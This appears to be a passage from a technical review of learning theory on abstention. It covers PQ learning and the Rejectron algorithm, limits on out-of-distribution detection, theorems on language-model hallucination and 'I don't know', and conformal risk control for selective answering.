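In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) allow a small number of errors so that they can give a guarantee for any test data. The learner receives n labelled examples from a training distribution P and n unlabelled inputs from a test distribution Q. Q can be any distribution, so the test inputs may be of new kinds or chosen by an adversary. One motivating example is a lung-scan classifier trained before 2019 and then used on scans of patients with COVID-19.

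The learner outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which it will answer. It "PQ-learns" a class of rules if, for every P, every Q and every true rule in the class, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ once n is large enough:

(share of P that it rejects) + (share of Q that it answers wrongly) ≤ ε.

The guarantee limits rejections on P, even though the queries come from Q, because no fixed limit is possible for Q. If Q has nothing in common with P, the learner may have to reject all of it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the rejection rate on Q exceeds the rate on P by at most the total variation distance between the two, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

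The error term also differs from selective risk because it counts wrong answers as a share of all test inputs, including rejected ones. If the learner answers 10% of Q and the error term is 2%, one in five of its answers may be wrong.

### Why the test inputs are necessary

Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true rule is an interval, and all 1,000 training examples happen to be negative. The positive interval, if there is one, must fit inside one of the roughly 1,000 gaps between neighbouring training points, and all of Q could lie in that gap. Without test data, a learner cannot identify the gap. Rejecting inputs in every gap means rejecting almost every familiar input, but if the learner accepts inputs in most gaps, Q may fall entirely inside an accepted one, where every answer is wrong.

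Given 1,000 unlabelled test inputs, the learner can count how many fall into each gap. In Goldwasser and colleagues' method, it rejects any gap that contains more than k of them and answers "negative" everywhere else. Since the interval occupies only one gap, at most k test inputs receive a wrong answer. With k = 20, the learner gets at most 2% of the test inputs wrong and rejects fewer than 50 gaps.

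A smaller k means fewer errors but more rejected gaps. If ε is k/n, the largest possible share of errors, the learner rejects fewer than 1/ε gaps. Each gap contains about 1/n of the familiar inputs, so the learner rejects roughly 1/(εn) of those inputs. The largest possible error share equals this rejected share when ε is 1/√n, which is where the square root in the general result comes from.

### The Rejectron algorithm

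Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this idea to other classes of rules:

1. Fit a classifier h that labels every training example correctly, and start by accepting all inputs.
2. Search the class for a rival rule that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If the rival disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject every input on which the two differ, and return to step 2.
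4. Otherwise stop, and use h on whatever is still accepted.

The search in step 2 can use an ordinary training procedure. The program builds an artificial dataset that contains each training example many times with its correct label, and each accepted test input once with the opposite of h's label. The rule with the fewest errors on this dataset is the rival.

The algorithm limits errors because the true rule fits the training data and is therefore a possible rival. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the accepted test inputs, the true rule would disagree with h on those inputs, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm also limits rejections of familiar inputs, because no rival differs from h on a training example. It runs for at most 1/ε rounds, so the region it rejects can't be complicated enough to miss all the training examples and still contain many familiar inputs.

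In the earlier example with a query at 5, suppose many test inputs lie near 5. If the class includes intervals, h might be [0.5, 10], and the rival [0.5, 1] leads the algorithm to reject everything between 1 and 10. If the class contains only thresholds, no rival labels 5 differently from h, so the algorithm accepts those inputs. Seeing the test inputs therefore does not correct a wrong class.

The size of the guarantee depends on the class's VC dimension d, which is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds, 2 for intervals and 3 for straight lines in a plane. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron rejects at most a share ε* of P and answers at most 2ε* of Q wrongly, where

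ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

For intervals with δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, this allows the learner to reject up to 13% of familiar inputs and answer up to 26% of test inputs wrongly. With a million examples of each kind, these figures fall to 1.5% and 3%. For some classes, no learner can improve on the order of magnitude √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled test data. Learning without any shift needs far fewer examples, because its error falls in proportion to d/n. The VC dimension of a typical neural network is at least of the order of its number of adjustable weights. With d equal to one million, the formula requires about 20 billion labelled examples to bring ε* down to 10%.

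These are worst-case figures, and simple versions can do much better on particular data. Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight handwritten lower-case letters and tested them on two mixtures. Half the test images were capitals in the first mixture and, in the second, near-copies of a few images the classifier was known to get wrong, each with one pixel slightly changed. SelectiveNet, a neural network that uses only training data to learn when to abstain, rejected mostly capitals in the first mixture and had an error rate of 0.8% on the images it accepted. It failed on the repeated errors in the second, as any method must if it decides which inputs to accept before seeing the test inputs. A simplified relative of Rejectron, which trains a second classifier to tell training images from test images, handled both mixtures.

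### Costs, noise and computing time

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, return to Chow's way of counting, in which an error costs 1 and an abstention costs c. Their learner considers every rule that fits the training data and chooses where to abstain so that its total cost would be as low as possible under the least favourable of these rules. Its expected cost per test input is at most

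c × (total variation distance between P and Q) + 2d log₂(3n) / n.

With c = 0.2, a distance of 0.1, intervals and n = 10,000, this is 0.02 + 0.006, or about 0.026. The second term is the usual one for learning without shift. The first is the loss the learner would have if it were told which region is unfamiliar and abstained there, so having to find that region itself adds almost nothing. This doesn't contradict the √(d/n) limit, because Kalai and Kanade's learner has no separate guarantee about rejections on P. They also warn against the strict rule of abstaining wherever the training data don't determine the label. That rule may mean abstaining on everything even when P and Q are identical, as on the two arcs.

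The guarantees described so far for shifted test data require some rule in the class to be exactly right. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the best rule errs on a share η of both the training and the test data, no learner can guarantee keeping both its error rate on the test data and its rejection rate on the training data below √(η/8). If the best rule errs 1% of the time, that limit is about 3.5%. Random label errors do less harm. Rejectron still works if each label is flipped with a probability safely below one half, but it needs more training data.

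Computing time is another obstacle, since finding the rule with the fewest errors is believed to be intractable for high-dimensional inputs, even when the boundaries are linear. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, avoid this problem by assuming that the training inputs follow a standard distribution, such as a Gaussian, while the test inputs may be anything. Their algorithm looks for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the test inputs than expected under the training distribution. It then removes the test inputs on which that polynomial is very large, nearly all of which must be outliers, and searches again.

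For noisy labels and linear boundaries in d dimensions, the running time grows roughly as d to the power 1/ε⁴. At ε = 0.1 that exponent is about 10,000, so the algorithm is efficient in theory but not in practice. Without noise, the exponent grows only with log(1/ε). Goel and colleagues also improve methods that reject a whole test set when they detect a shift. Earlier versions could reject the whole set because of a tiny shift, while theirs tolerate a moderate one.

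Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, adapted Rejectron to neural networks and decision trees. They list three obstacles to using the original algorithm: it handles only two labels, it needs an artificial dataset whose size grows with the square of the training set's size, and it has no protection against overfitting. The last is the most serious, because a flexible network can fit the training data and still disagree with h almost anywhere.

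Their method, the Detectron, therefore trains one group of networks to disagree with the deployed model on the new inputs, and another to disagree with it on fresh inputs from the familiar source. If disagreement is clearly easier on the new inputs, the method raises an alarm. It detected shifts from as few as ten test inputs. But the alarm applies to the whole batch, and the method lacks Rejectron's bound on wrong answers.

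### Sequences of actions

An agent that acts step by step faces a harder version of the problem, since one bad action can take it into situations that its training never covered. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to this setting. The learner imitates an expert. It has records of the expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only of the expert's situations in the test environment. For a self-driving car, the training data could be records from a fleet with sensors, and the test data could be ordinary dashcam footage from a new city. The learner must rarely stop in the training environment, and in the test environment it must do about as well as the expert until it stops.

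Running Rejectron separately at each of H steps would work, but the number of demonstrations it needs grows with H², a factor of 10,000 for a task of 100 steps. SeqRejectron, an algorithm by Goel and colleagues, checks whole sequences instead. It picks one policy that fits the demonstrations, along with a few other policies, called validators, that fit them equally well. The agent follows the chosen policy until any validator would take a different action, then stops.

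A few validators are enough because of a symmetry. Suppose someone draws K validators and one challenger at random from the same pool of fitting policies. Each of these K + 1 policies is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the chosen one, so the challenger is strictly first with a probability of at most 1/(K + 1). With 99 validators that is at most 1%, regardless of the length of the task or the size of the pool. Goel and colleagues use a result from game theory to extend this from a random challenger to every policy in the pool, including the expert's own.

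When the expert acts partly at random, one disagreement means little, so the algorithm adds up small differences between policies and stops when the total exceeds a budget. This requires more demonstrations, and the number grows at least as fast as 1/ε³. Goel and colleagues also cover experts who don't quite match any policy in the class, and their guarantees weaken gradually as the mismatch grows.

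The guarantee covers only losses that occur before the agent stops. Stopping is harmless for a car that can pull over, but perhaps not for a car in the middle of a junction or a half-finished treatment. The guarantee also requires that the expert has already worked in the test environment, so it doesn't apply in places where nobody has yet done the task.

### When nothing is known about the unfamiliar data

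In most research on OOD detection, the learner trains only on familiar data, without seeing any test inputs, and must later separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when this is possible in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They consider a collection of situations, each defined by a familiar source, an unfamiliar source and the share of queries that come from the unfamiliar one. Detection is learnable for that collection if a single algorithm, trained on familiar data alone, comes as close as desired to the best detector in its class once it has enough examples. The same number of examples must suffice for every situation in the collection.

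If the sources of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, perfect detection is impossible because the same input can come from either. Fang and colleagues prove that a learner cannot reliably find even the detector with the lowest possible error rate. For example, suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and unfamiliar ones from 1 to 3. If 10% of queries are unfamiliar, accepting everything between 1 and 2 leads to errors on 5% of queries, and rejecting it leads to errors on 45%. If 90% are unfamiliar, the figures are reversed. The training data are identical in both cases, so the learner has no basis for deciding whether to accept or reject inputs in the overlap.

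Fang and colleagues prove that even when the sources have no inputs in common, detection is not learnable if the class of detectors has a finite VC dimension, the condition that makes ordinary learning work. They conjectured that detection would be learnable if the class also contained a perfect detector for every situation. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) disproves this conjecture. It also shows that detection can remain unlearnable with no restriction on the detectors, even if the number of examples may differ from one situation to another.

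Each detector in the counterexample accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. The unfamiliar source always sends the same number z, which the familiar source never sends. After any finite number of familiar examples, infinitely many numbers, including z, have not appeared. A learner that accepts unseen numbers will always accept z, and one that rejects them will reject nearly all familiar inputs. This class of detectors has a VC dimension of 1, the same as thresholds.

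Detection becomes learnable again under further assumptions about the sources. The table lists the main cases from Garov and Chaudhuri for inputs with two or more dimensions. The last column shows whether the designer can know in advance how many examples are needed.

| What the designer assumes | Learnable? | Sample size known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| No shared inputs | No | No |
| A known minimum gap between the sources | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
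| No shared inputs, and one source has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No shared inputs, and the familiar region is convex (no dents or holes) | No | No |
| The same, and the familiar inputs have a density | Yes | No |

If the width of the gap is known, the learner accepts any input that is less than that distance from a training example. A smooth density, one that can't change faster than a known rate, has a similar effect because it keeps most of one source's data away from the other source. Convexity alone isn't enough, for the same reason as in the example of the two arcs. If nearly all the familiar inputs lie on the edge of a disc, the region enclosed by any finite sample misses almost all of them. A density rules this out because it puts no probability on the edge.

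Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable when the sources share no inputs, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the class contains almost every conceivable detector. Digital images meet the first two conditions in principle, but a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ forms, so finiteness doesn't help in practice.

Assuming a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is still an assumption about where the boundary lies, and it can be wrong. Suppose the training inputs fill the range from 0 to 1 and the designer assumes a gap of 0.5, but unfamiliar inputs actually begin at 1.2. The learner then accepts an input at 1.3 as familiar, with no sign of the error. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data happen to have convenient properties, such as a gap. If so, a good benchmark score is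 evidence of good performance in deployment only to the extent that the deployment data share those properties.

### Why the two sets of theorems don't conflict

PQ learning works for any Q, whether or not it overlaps with P, while OOD detection can fail even when the sources are fully separate. Errors are defined differently in the two theories. In PQ learning, labeling an unfamiliar input correctly is a success, so the learner doesn't need to identify its source. Overlap does no harm because the same input has the same correct label in both sources. In OOD detection, accepting an unfamiliar input is always an error. PQ learning in its basic form doesn't cover inputs that have no correct label, such as a selfie given to a classifier with labels only for dishes.

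A PQ learner also sees a sample of test inputs, which an OOD detector does not. In the counterexample with the single number z, that sample would contain z repeatedly, so the learner could reject z. PQ learning also assumes a known class of rules, which limits what the labels can be away from the training data. OOD detection makes no such assumption about labels, so it needs assumptions about the inputs instead.

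A deployed system can often collect the sample of test inputs, since an online service receives a steady stream of queries. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the algorithm on each day's inputs and sending the rejected ones to people for inspection. This may catch a cluster of strange lung scans, but only after the first patients have had their results. The sample also contains only queries that have already arrived, so the guarantee no longer holds if the stream changes again. A system that handles rare, serious cases may never collect enough of them.

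Whether labels stay the same depends on the task. A handwritten "a" remains an "a", but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a change in the law can alter which images count as illegal. The correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" also changes while the question stays the same. As Ginsberg and colleagues note, no method can detect such a change from unlabelled inputs, so the operator has to check whether a sample of recent answers is correct.

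The hardest requirement to meet is a known class of rules that contains the true one. A tax office can justify a threshold because the law sets one, and an engineer may be able to derive the form of a rule from physics. Nobody has a comparable argument for photographs or medical scans. A broad class is likely to contain the true rule, but the rules in it that fit the training data disagree on most unfamiliar inputs, so the system abstains on them. A narrower class lets the system answer more often but is more likely to exclude the true rule, and the training data can't show whether it does if the candidate rules differ only on inputs outside that data. Conformal methods avoid this choice because they assume no class of rules, but they need new cases to resemble the calibration data. Theorems about text generation use different assumptions because a question may have many acceptable answers.

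## What is proved about errors and "I don't know" in language models

Because a language model can respond to a question with any text, researchers who prove theorems about these models divide the possible responses into errors and valid responses, which include "I don't know". They then study when a model must produce errors.

### From generating text to judging it

Kalai and colleagues study pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. They assume that the training text contains no errors. The model may still produce errors, because it sees only a finite sample of that text.

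Their proof compares generating text with judging whether a given text is valid. Half the texts in the judging test come from the training source and are valid. The other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge: it accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If |V| is the number of valid texts, then

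generation error rate ≥ 2 × (share of texts misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of training texts above the threshold and the share of the model's outputs above it.

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the judge's mistakes are the errors it accepts. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the judging test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the share misjudged. Below the threshold, the judge's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. If a share b of the training source lies there, these texts add b/2 to the share misjudged. The model must put a probability of at least b − δ on texts below the threshold. There are at most |V| valid texts there, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they take up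 at most |V|/|E| of this probability and the rest goes to errors.

For example, suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it, so the judge rejects them all, including the right one, and misjudges half of the test. Since δ is zero, the generation error rate must be at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

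Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes δ small. If δ were not zero, multiplying all probabilities above the threshold by a common factor would improve the model's predictions, so training would not have reached an optimum. This kind of calibration concerns how often the model generates certain texts. It doesn't show that a chatbot that states 80% confidence is right 80% of the time.

### Facts that appear only once

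A second theorem covers facts with no pattern behind them. Each question has one right answer, which is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions, as birthdays roughly are. Let s be the share of the N training examples that answer a question no other example answers. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a calibrated pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

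How close the lower bound on the error rate is to s depends on the amount of data. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else, so s is 20%. The two correction terms subtract 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a calibrated model has an error rate of at least 18%. With only 10,000 statements, the second correction is 90 points, which makes the bound useless. Because s is a share of statements, not people, it would still be 20% if the other 80 million statements all concerned celebrities, even though most people in the data would then appear only once.

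Birthdays that appear once in training indicate how many birthdays are missing, although the model can memorize them and so doesn't get them wrong. The share of examples seen once, f₁/n, estimates the probability that the next question concerns someone new. The Wikidata estimator used the same ratio. Kalai and colleagues give the proof in a supplement. Because training reveals nothing about a missing birthday, the proof can treat the date as if it were drawn after training ended. On average, any judge is then wrong on half of its test for that person, and doubling this half gives the full share of missing birthdays.

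Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate is close to s, so the bound can't be improved much. The learner memorizes every answer it has seen. For other questions, it says "I don't know" as often as the training text does and otherwise picks an answer at random.

This learner shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text is not enough. Suppose the text contains a date for 90% of people and "I don't know" for the rest. A model that reproduces these frequencies will give a date 90% of the time when asked about people it has never encountered. This happens because the writers put "I don't know" where they lacked the date themselves, and the model lacks it for different people.

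The bound is uninformative for facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, which models rarely get wrong. But models have often invented references to books and articles, even though real references usually appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that such errors may be caused by poor models, and give the example of the trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. To complete "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", it uses only the words "out of". It therefore can't choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind" in both cases, and its error rate is at least one half.

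### What later training can change

The theorem limits calibrated models, but developers train models further after pretraining, which can make them less calibrated. If this later training teaches the birthday model to say "I don't know" about everyone missing from its data, the model will abstain far more often than the training text did. δ then rises by about 20 points, and the lower bound falls to zero. Kalai and colleagues accept this consequence, writing that models should be poorly calibrated in this sense after such training. In the same article, they report that four leading models mostly abstained more when the prompt offered more credit for abstaining.

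Giving up calibration is not enough by itself to prevent errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, consider a model that gives nonzero probability to statements absent from its training data. They assume that true statements are rare and that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If at most K statements are true and |U| are unseen, there is a chance of at least 1 − K/|U| that the model also gives nonzero probability to false statements. When K/|U| is one in a million, there is a 99% chance that at least 99.99% of the model's new statements, weighted by how often it makes them, are false.

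This figure shows how strong the assumption is. A model that has learned to add can correctly produce a sum it has never seen, because unseen sums are not all equally likely to be true. The theorem therefore suits birthdays better than arithmetic. Das and Srivastava interpret hallucination as the result of making new statements without feedback on whether they are true, and suggest that feedback may reduce it.

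### Detecting hallucinations in the limit

Developers could also leave the model unchanged and build a separate program to detect its errors. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies when this is possible by adapting a game that E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967.

In Gold's game, an adversary picks a language, meaning a set of strings, from a known list of candidates. The adversary shows the learner strings from the language one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, but every string in the language must eventually appear. After each example, the learner guesses which language it is. The learner identifies the language in the limit if all its guesses are right from some point on, even if it can't tell when it has reached that point.

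In Karbasi and colleagues' version, the language K is the set of true statements, and G is the set of statements the model can produce. The detector receives examples from K and can check whether any particular statement is in G. After each example, it must decide whether the model hallucinates, meaning that G contains a statement outside K.

Errors are easy to detect for some collections. Suppose the true statements are the multiples of an unknown number. Once that number has appeared among the examples, it equals their greatest common divisor, and the detector can search the model's outputs for anything that is not a multiple of it. Karbasi and colleagues state that no detector exists for this collection, but this seems to be a slip, since the method above meets their definition.

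In a harder case, the valid ticket numbers either run from 1 to some last number or go on forever, and the model can produce any number. The adversary shows ticket 1 over and over. If that is the only valid ticket, the model hallucinates, so the detector must eventually report a hallucination. Once it does, the adversary repeats ticket 2 until the detector reports a hallucination again, which it must do because 2 could be the last valid ticket. The adversary then does the same with ticket 3 and every later number. Since every number eventually appears, all tickets are valid and the model never hallucinates, but the detector raises infinitely many false alarms.

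Karbasi and colleagues prove that a collection allows detection exactly when it allows identification. If a learner can identify the language, a detector can compare the model's outputs with the learner's current guess. Conversely, if a detector exists, the learner can use it to test each candidate set as if the set were a model's output. If a candidate lacks some true statement, the examples eventually rule it out. If it contains all the true statements and some false ones, the examples can't rule it out, but the detector can. The learner guesses the earliest candidate on the list that passes both checks. Dana Angluin determined in 1980 which collections allow identification. Few do, so detection from true examples alone is usually impossible.

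Detection becomes possible for every countable collection if the detector also sees false statements labelled as false. The adversary must then show every possible statement, true or false, with its correct label. The detector reports a hallucination once it finds a statement labelled false that the model can produce. In the ticket example, if the list ends at 5, ticket 6 eventually appears with the label "false", and the detector's report is right from then on. Unlabelled test inputs in PQ learning similarly make an otherwise impossible guarantee possible.

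The theorem guarantees a correct verdict only in the limit, so there is no deadline by which the detector must be right. Until it finds a labelled error, the detector reports that the model does not hallucinate, and an operator cannot tell from this whether the model is sound or the error hasn't appeared yet. The theorem also ignores computing time and assumes that every label is correct. The detector's verdict covers the whole model, so a model that can produce one falsehood among a billion truths counts as hallucinating, whereas a system deciding whether to answer a particular question needs a judgement about that question. Karbasi and colleagues present the result as support for training with human feedback, but they leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether it can tolerate wrong labels.

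Producing true statements is easier in this setting than detecting false ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for every countable collection of infinite languages, a generator that sees only true examples can eventually produce only new, true statements. The generator can keep to a small part of the language, while a detector must judge whatever the model produces. Later researchers showed that, for many collections, a generator must either make errors or leave out part of the language. Abstention involves a similar tradeoff, in which a model answers fewer questions to be more accurate on those it does answer.

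### The consistent reasoning paradox

Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, start from the fact that people can word the same problem in many ways. In their main example, a patient receives two treatments with dose rates a₁ and a₂ per second and needs a total dose of 1. The problem is to find how long each treatment should last to minimize the total time. If a₁ = 1/10 and a₂ = 1/2, the answer is 0 seconds of the first and 2 seconds of the second. In general, the patient should receive only the faster treatment, but if the rates are equal, every way of dividing the dose is equally good.

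The wording may describe a rate through a computer program that prints the number to any desired accuracy. There are infinitely many such programs for 1/2. This causes trouble even when a₂ is fixed at 1/2 and only a₁ varies, so that just one problem in the collection is a tie. If each problem has a single permitted wording, a specialized system can always be right. It stores an answer for the wording of the tie, and for any other wording it computes digits of a₁ until it is clear which rate is higher.

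If questions can be worded in any way, a system that always answers will get some of them wrong. Roughly, an opponent who has the system's code writes a program for a₁ that runs the system on this very question. While the system is still working, the program prints 0.5000 and further zeros. Once the system answers, the program switches to digits that put a₁ slightly above or below 1/2, whichever makes the answer wrong. A system that waits for the digits to settle the question never answers, because the program prints zeros for as long as the system waits.

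Bastounis and colleagues prove that a system which always answers and accepts every equivalent wording of a problem must fail on infinitely many wordings, even with unlimited time and memory. They call this a paradox because a specialized system that doesn't accept every wording can solve all the same problems. In the programming language MATLAB, one of the failing questions is at most about 3,300 characters longer than the system's own code. Adding a program to check the answers doesn't solve this, because every checker, even a randomized one, does no better than a coin flip on at least one input.

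The solution is to let the system say "I don't know". Bastounis and colleagues describe a system that takes a question and a time limit of M minutes. In the simplified example, it computes digits of a₁ until they show that the two rates differ or the time runs out. If it finds a difference, it gives the answer with a proof. Otherwise, it says "I don't know". Suppose a₁ exceeds 1/2 by 10⁻²⁰ and the system computes one digit per minute. It says "I don't know" if M is 10 and answers correctly if M is 30. If the rates are equal, it says "I don't know" however large M is.

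Bastounis and colleagues define an "I don't know" function for such a system, which is 1 for each question that the system answers at some time limit and 0 for each question that it never answers. A correct answer within the limit shows that the value is 1, but no amount of waiting can show that it is 0. They prove that no program can compute this function for their collection if the system must answer every question that has a unique solution. Designers therefore can't replace the giving-up parameter M with a rule that identifies in advance the questions the system will never answer. The system never gives a wrong answer, but it can't distinguish questions that need more time from those it will never answer.

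The result has little direct bearing on everyday questions, such as a nurse's question about two printed dose rates, because it concerns questions about a program that contains the chatbot's own code. Bastounis and colleagues show ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude solving one instance of the treatment problem and failing another. These chatbots also make ordinary arithmetic mistakes, so the failures are weak evidence that the theorem explains their behaviour.

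In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) builds on the paradox to argue that benchmarks should give credit for abstaining. Ravikumar does not claim that current models have the consistency the theorem requires, or that practical methods such as a confidence threshold compute the formal "I don't know" function. The argument for new scoring is based on agreement between the theorem and two experimental studies of other failures. Ravikumar also calls benchmark reform necessary for closing the gap that the theorem identifies, but this does not follow from the theorem, because Bastounis and colleagues construct their abstaining system without changing any benchmarks.

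### Is hallucination inevitable?

Many people have argued that language models will always hallucinate, including Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli in a 2024 paper based on computability theory. The theorem that best supports this claim is that no program can decide every yes-or-no question about what programs do. A system that must answer "yes" or "no" to all of these questions is therefore sometimes wrong, however much data it has. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, traces the theorem to the work of Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in the 1930s.

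No system that always responds can answer every yes-or-no question correctly. Let H be a system that always responds with "yes", "no" or an abstention, and let D be a program that runs H on the question "Will D print 1?" If H outputs "yes", D prints 0. If H outputs "no" or abstains, D prints 1. Either definite answer from H is therefore wrong. Abstaining preserves H's accuracy but reduces its coverage, because D then prints 1 and the correct answer was "yes", which anyone could find by running D.

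Imamura proves a general version of this trade-off. No program that always responds can answer "yes" to every statement provable in a standard formal theory of arithmetic and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may answer "I don't know" to all the others. A program that searches for proofs without a time limit would eventually settle every provable or refutable statement, but it would run forever on the rest instead of answering "I don't know". Some narrower fields don't have this obstacle. For example, an algorithm can correctly answer every question in arithmetic with addition but no multiplication.

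Hallucination is not inevitable when a system is allowed to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample in their 2025 version, a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, works out well-formed sums such as 3 + 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates as long as its database is correct, but it can't answer most of what people ask a chatbot.

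A system that is allowed to abstain can thus avoid errors, but only by leaving some questions unanswered, at least when the questions are as hard as those about arbitrary programs. Being allowed to abstain doesn't ensure that it will abstain on the right questions. Imamura's theorem concerns the worst case and gives no estimate of how often a deployed chatbot must err or how many ordinary questions it would have to decline.

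## Statistical certificates for abstention and how they fail when data change

An operator can check whether a chatbot abstains on the right questions by testing it on questions with known answers. If future questions come from the same distribution, the results also give a guarantee about them. The operator collects a calibration set of labelled cases not used in training and gives each of the system's answers a confidence score, such as the number of repeated attempts that agree. The system then answers only when its score reaches a threshold the operator chooses. This rule is certified if the error rate among the calibration answers that reach the threshold is low enough after a correction for chance.

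The assumption is exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from a single source satisfy it.

### The argument from exchangeability

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, bases its guarantee on ranks. It gives each input x and candidate label y a score s(x, y), which is high if the label looks unusual for that input. With 99 calibration cases and one new case, the score of the new case's true label is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, ignoring ties, so it has a 10% chance of being among the ten highest. If the system returns every label that scores no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, the set has a 90% chance of containing the true label. For n calibration cases and an accepted error rate α, the threshold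 is the calibration score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the argument from sets of labels to any bounded loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. For abstention, the loss is 1 if the system gives a wrong answer and 0 if it gives a right answer or abstains. Let R(λ) be the average loss on the calibration set at threshold λ. The rule chooses the lowest λ for which

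n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The second term counts the new case as an error. By the theorem, the expected loss on that case is then at most α.

To see why, suppose an operator also knows the new case's label and picks the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. The new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that threshold is also at most α. The real operator assumes the new case has the largest possible loss, so they pick a threshold at least as high, which cannot increase the loss.

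Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, reduce this to a short procedure. They rank the wrong calibration answers from most to least confident and round (n + 1)α down to a whole number j. The system then gives only answers that are more confident than the j-th wrong one. With n = 199 calibration cases and a target α of 5%, j is 10, so nine wrong calibration answers pass. Adding one for the new case makes 10 out of 200, which equals the 5% target.

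The textbook version of the theorem, in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), averages over calibration sets as well as new cases, so an unlucky calibration set can produce a threshold that is too loose. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a program that outlines polyps in images of the gut, using 1,000 calibration images and a target of missing at most 10% of each polyp on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits exceeded 10%.

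### Abstention for language models

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applied this rule to Google's Gemini Pro. For each question, the model wrote a main answer and ten more with added randomness. The confidence score was the number of those ten that the model judged to match the main answer. The method kept the rate of wrong answers within its targets on two sets of questions. On the set with longer answers, it abstained much less often than a rule based on the probability of the answer's text, because that probability falls with length whether or not the answer is right.

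Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between attempts cannot reveal an error the model repeats every time. The guarantee still holds, because such errors also occur in the calibration set and raise the threshold. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) likewise note that their guarantee holds however inaccurate the score is, but that a poor score makes the system withhold more.

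Like the bound for PQ learning, this guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all queries, not selective risk, which is their share of answered queries. In one of Chen and Li's tests, a model submitted answers to 41.0% of mathematics problems, with 33.9% of all problems answered correctly and 7.1% incorrectly. Its selective risk was therefore 7.1/41.0, or about 17%.

The theorem doesn't cover selective risk, because selective risk can rise as the threshold rises. Suppose a system answers two queries, one correctly and one incorrectly. If a stricter threshold removes the correct answer, selective risk rises from 50% to 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their rule can miss its target by almost any amount for such losses. According to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), the rule can still work if the calibration set is large relative to the number of candidate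 thresholds.

Another solution is to calculate an upper limit on selective risk for each threshold, with 95% confidence for example, and to accept only thresholds whose limit is within the target. If all m calibration answers above a threshold are right, the limit u satisfies

(1 − u)ᵐ = 0.05.

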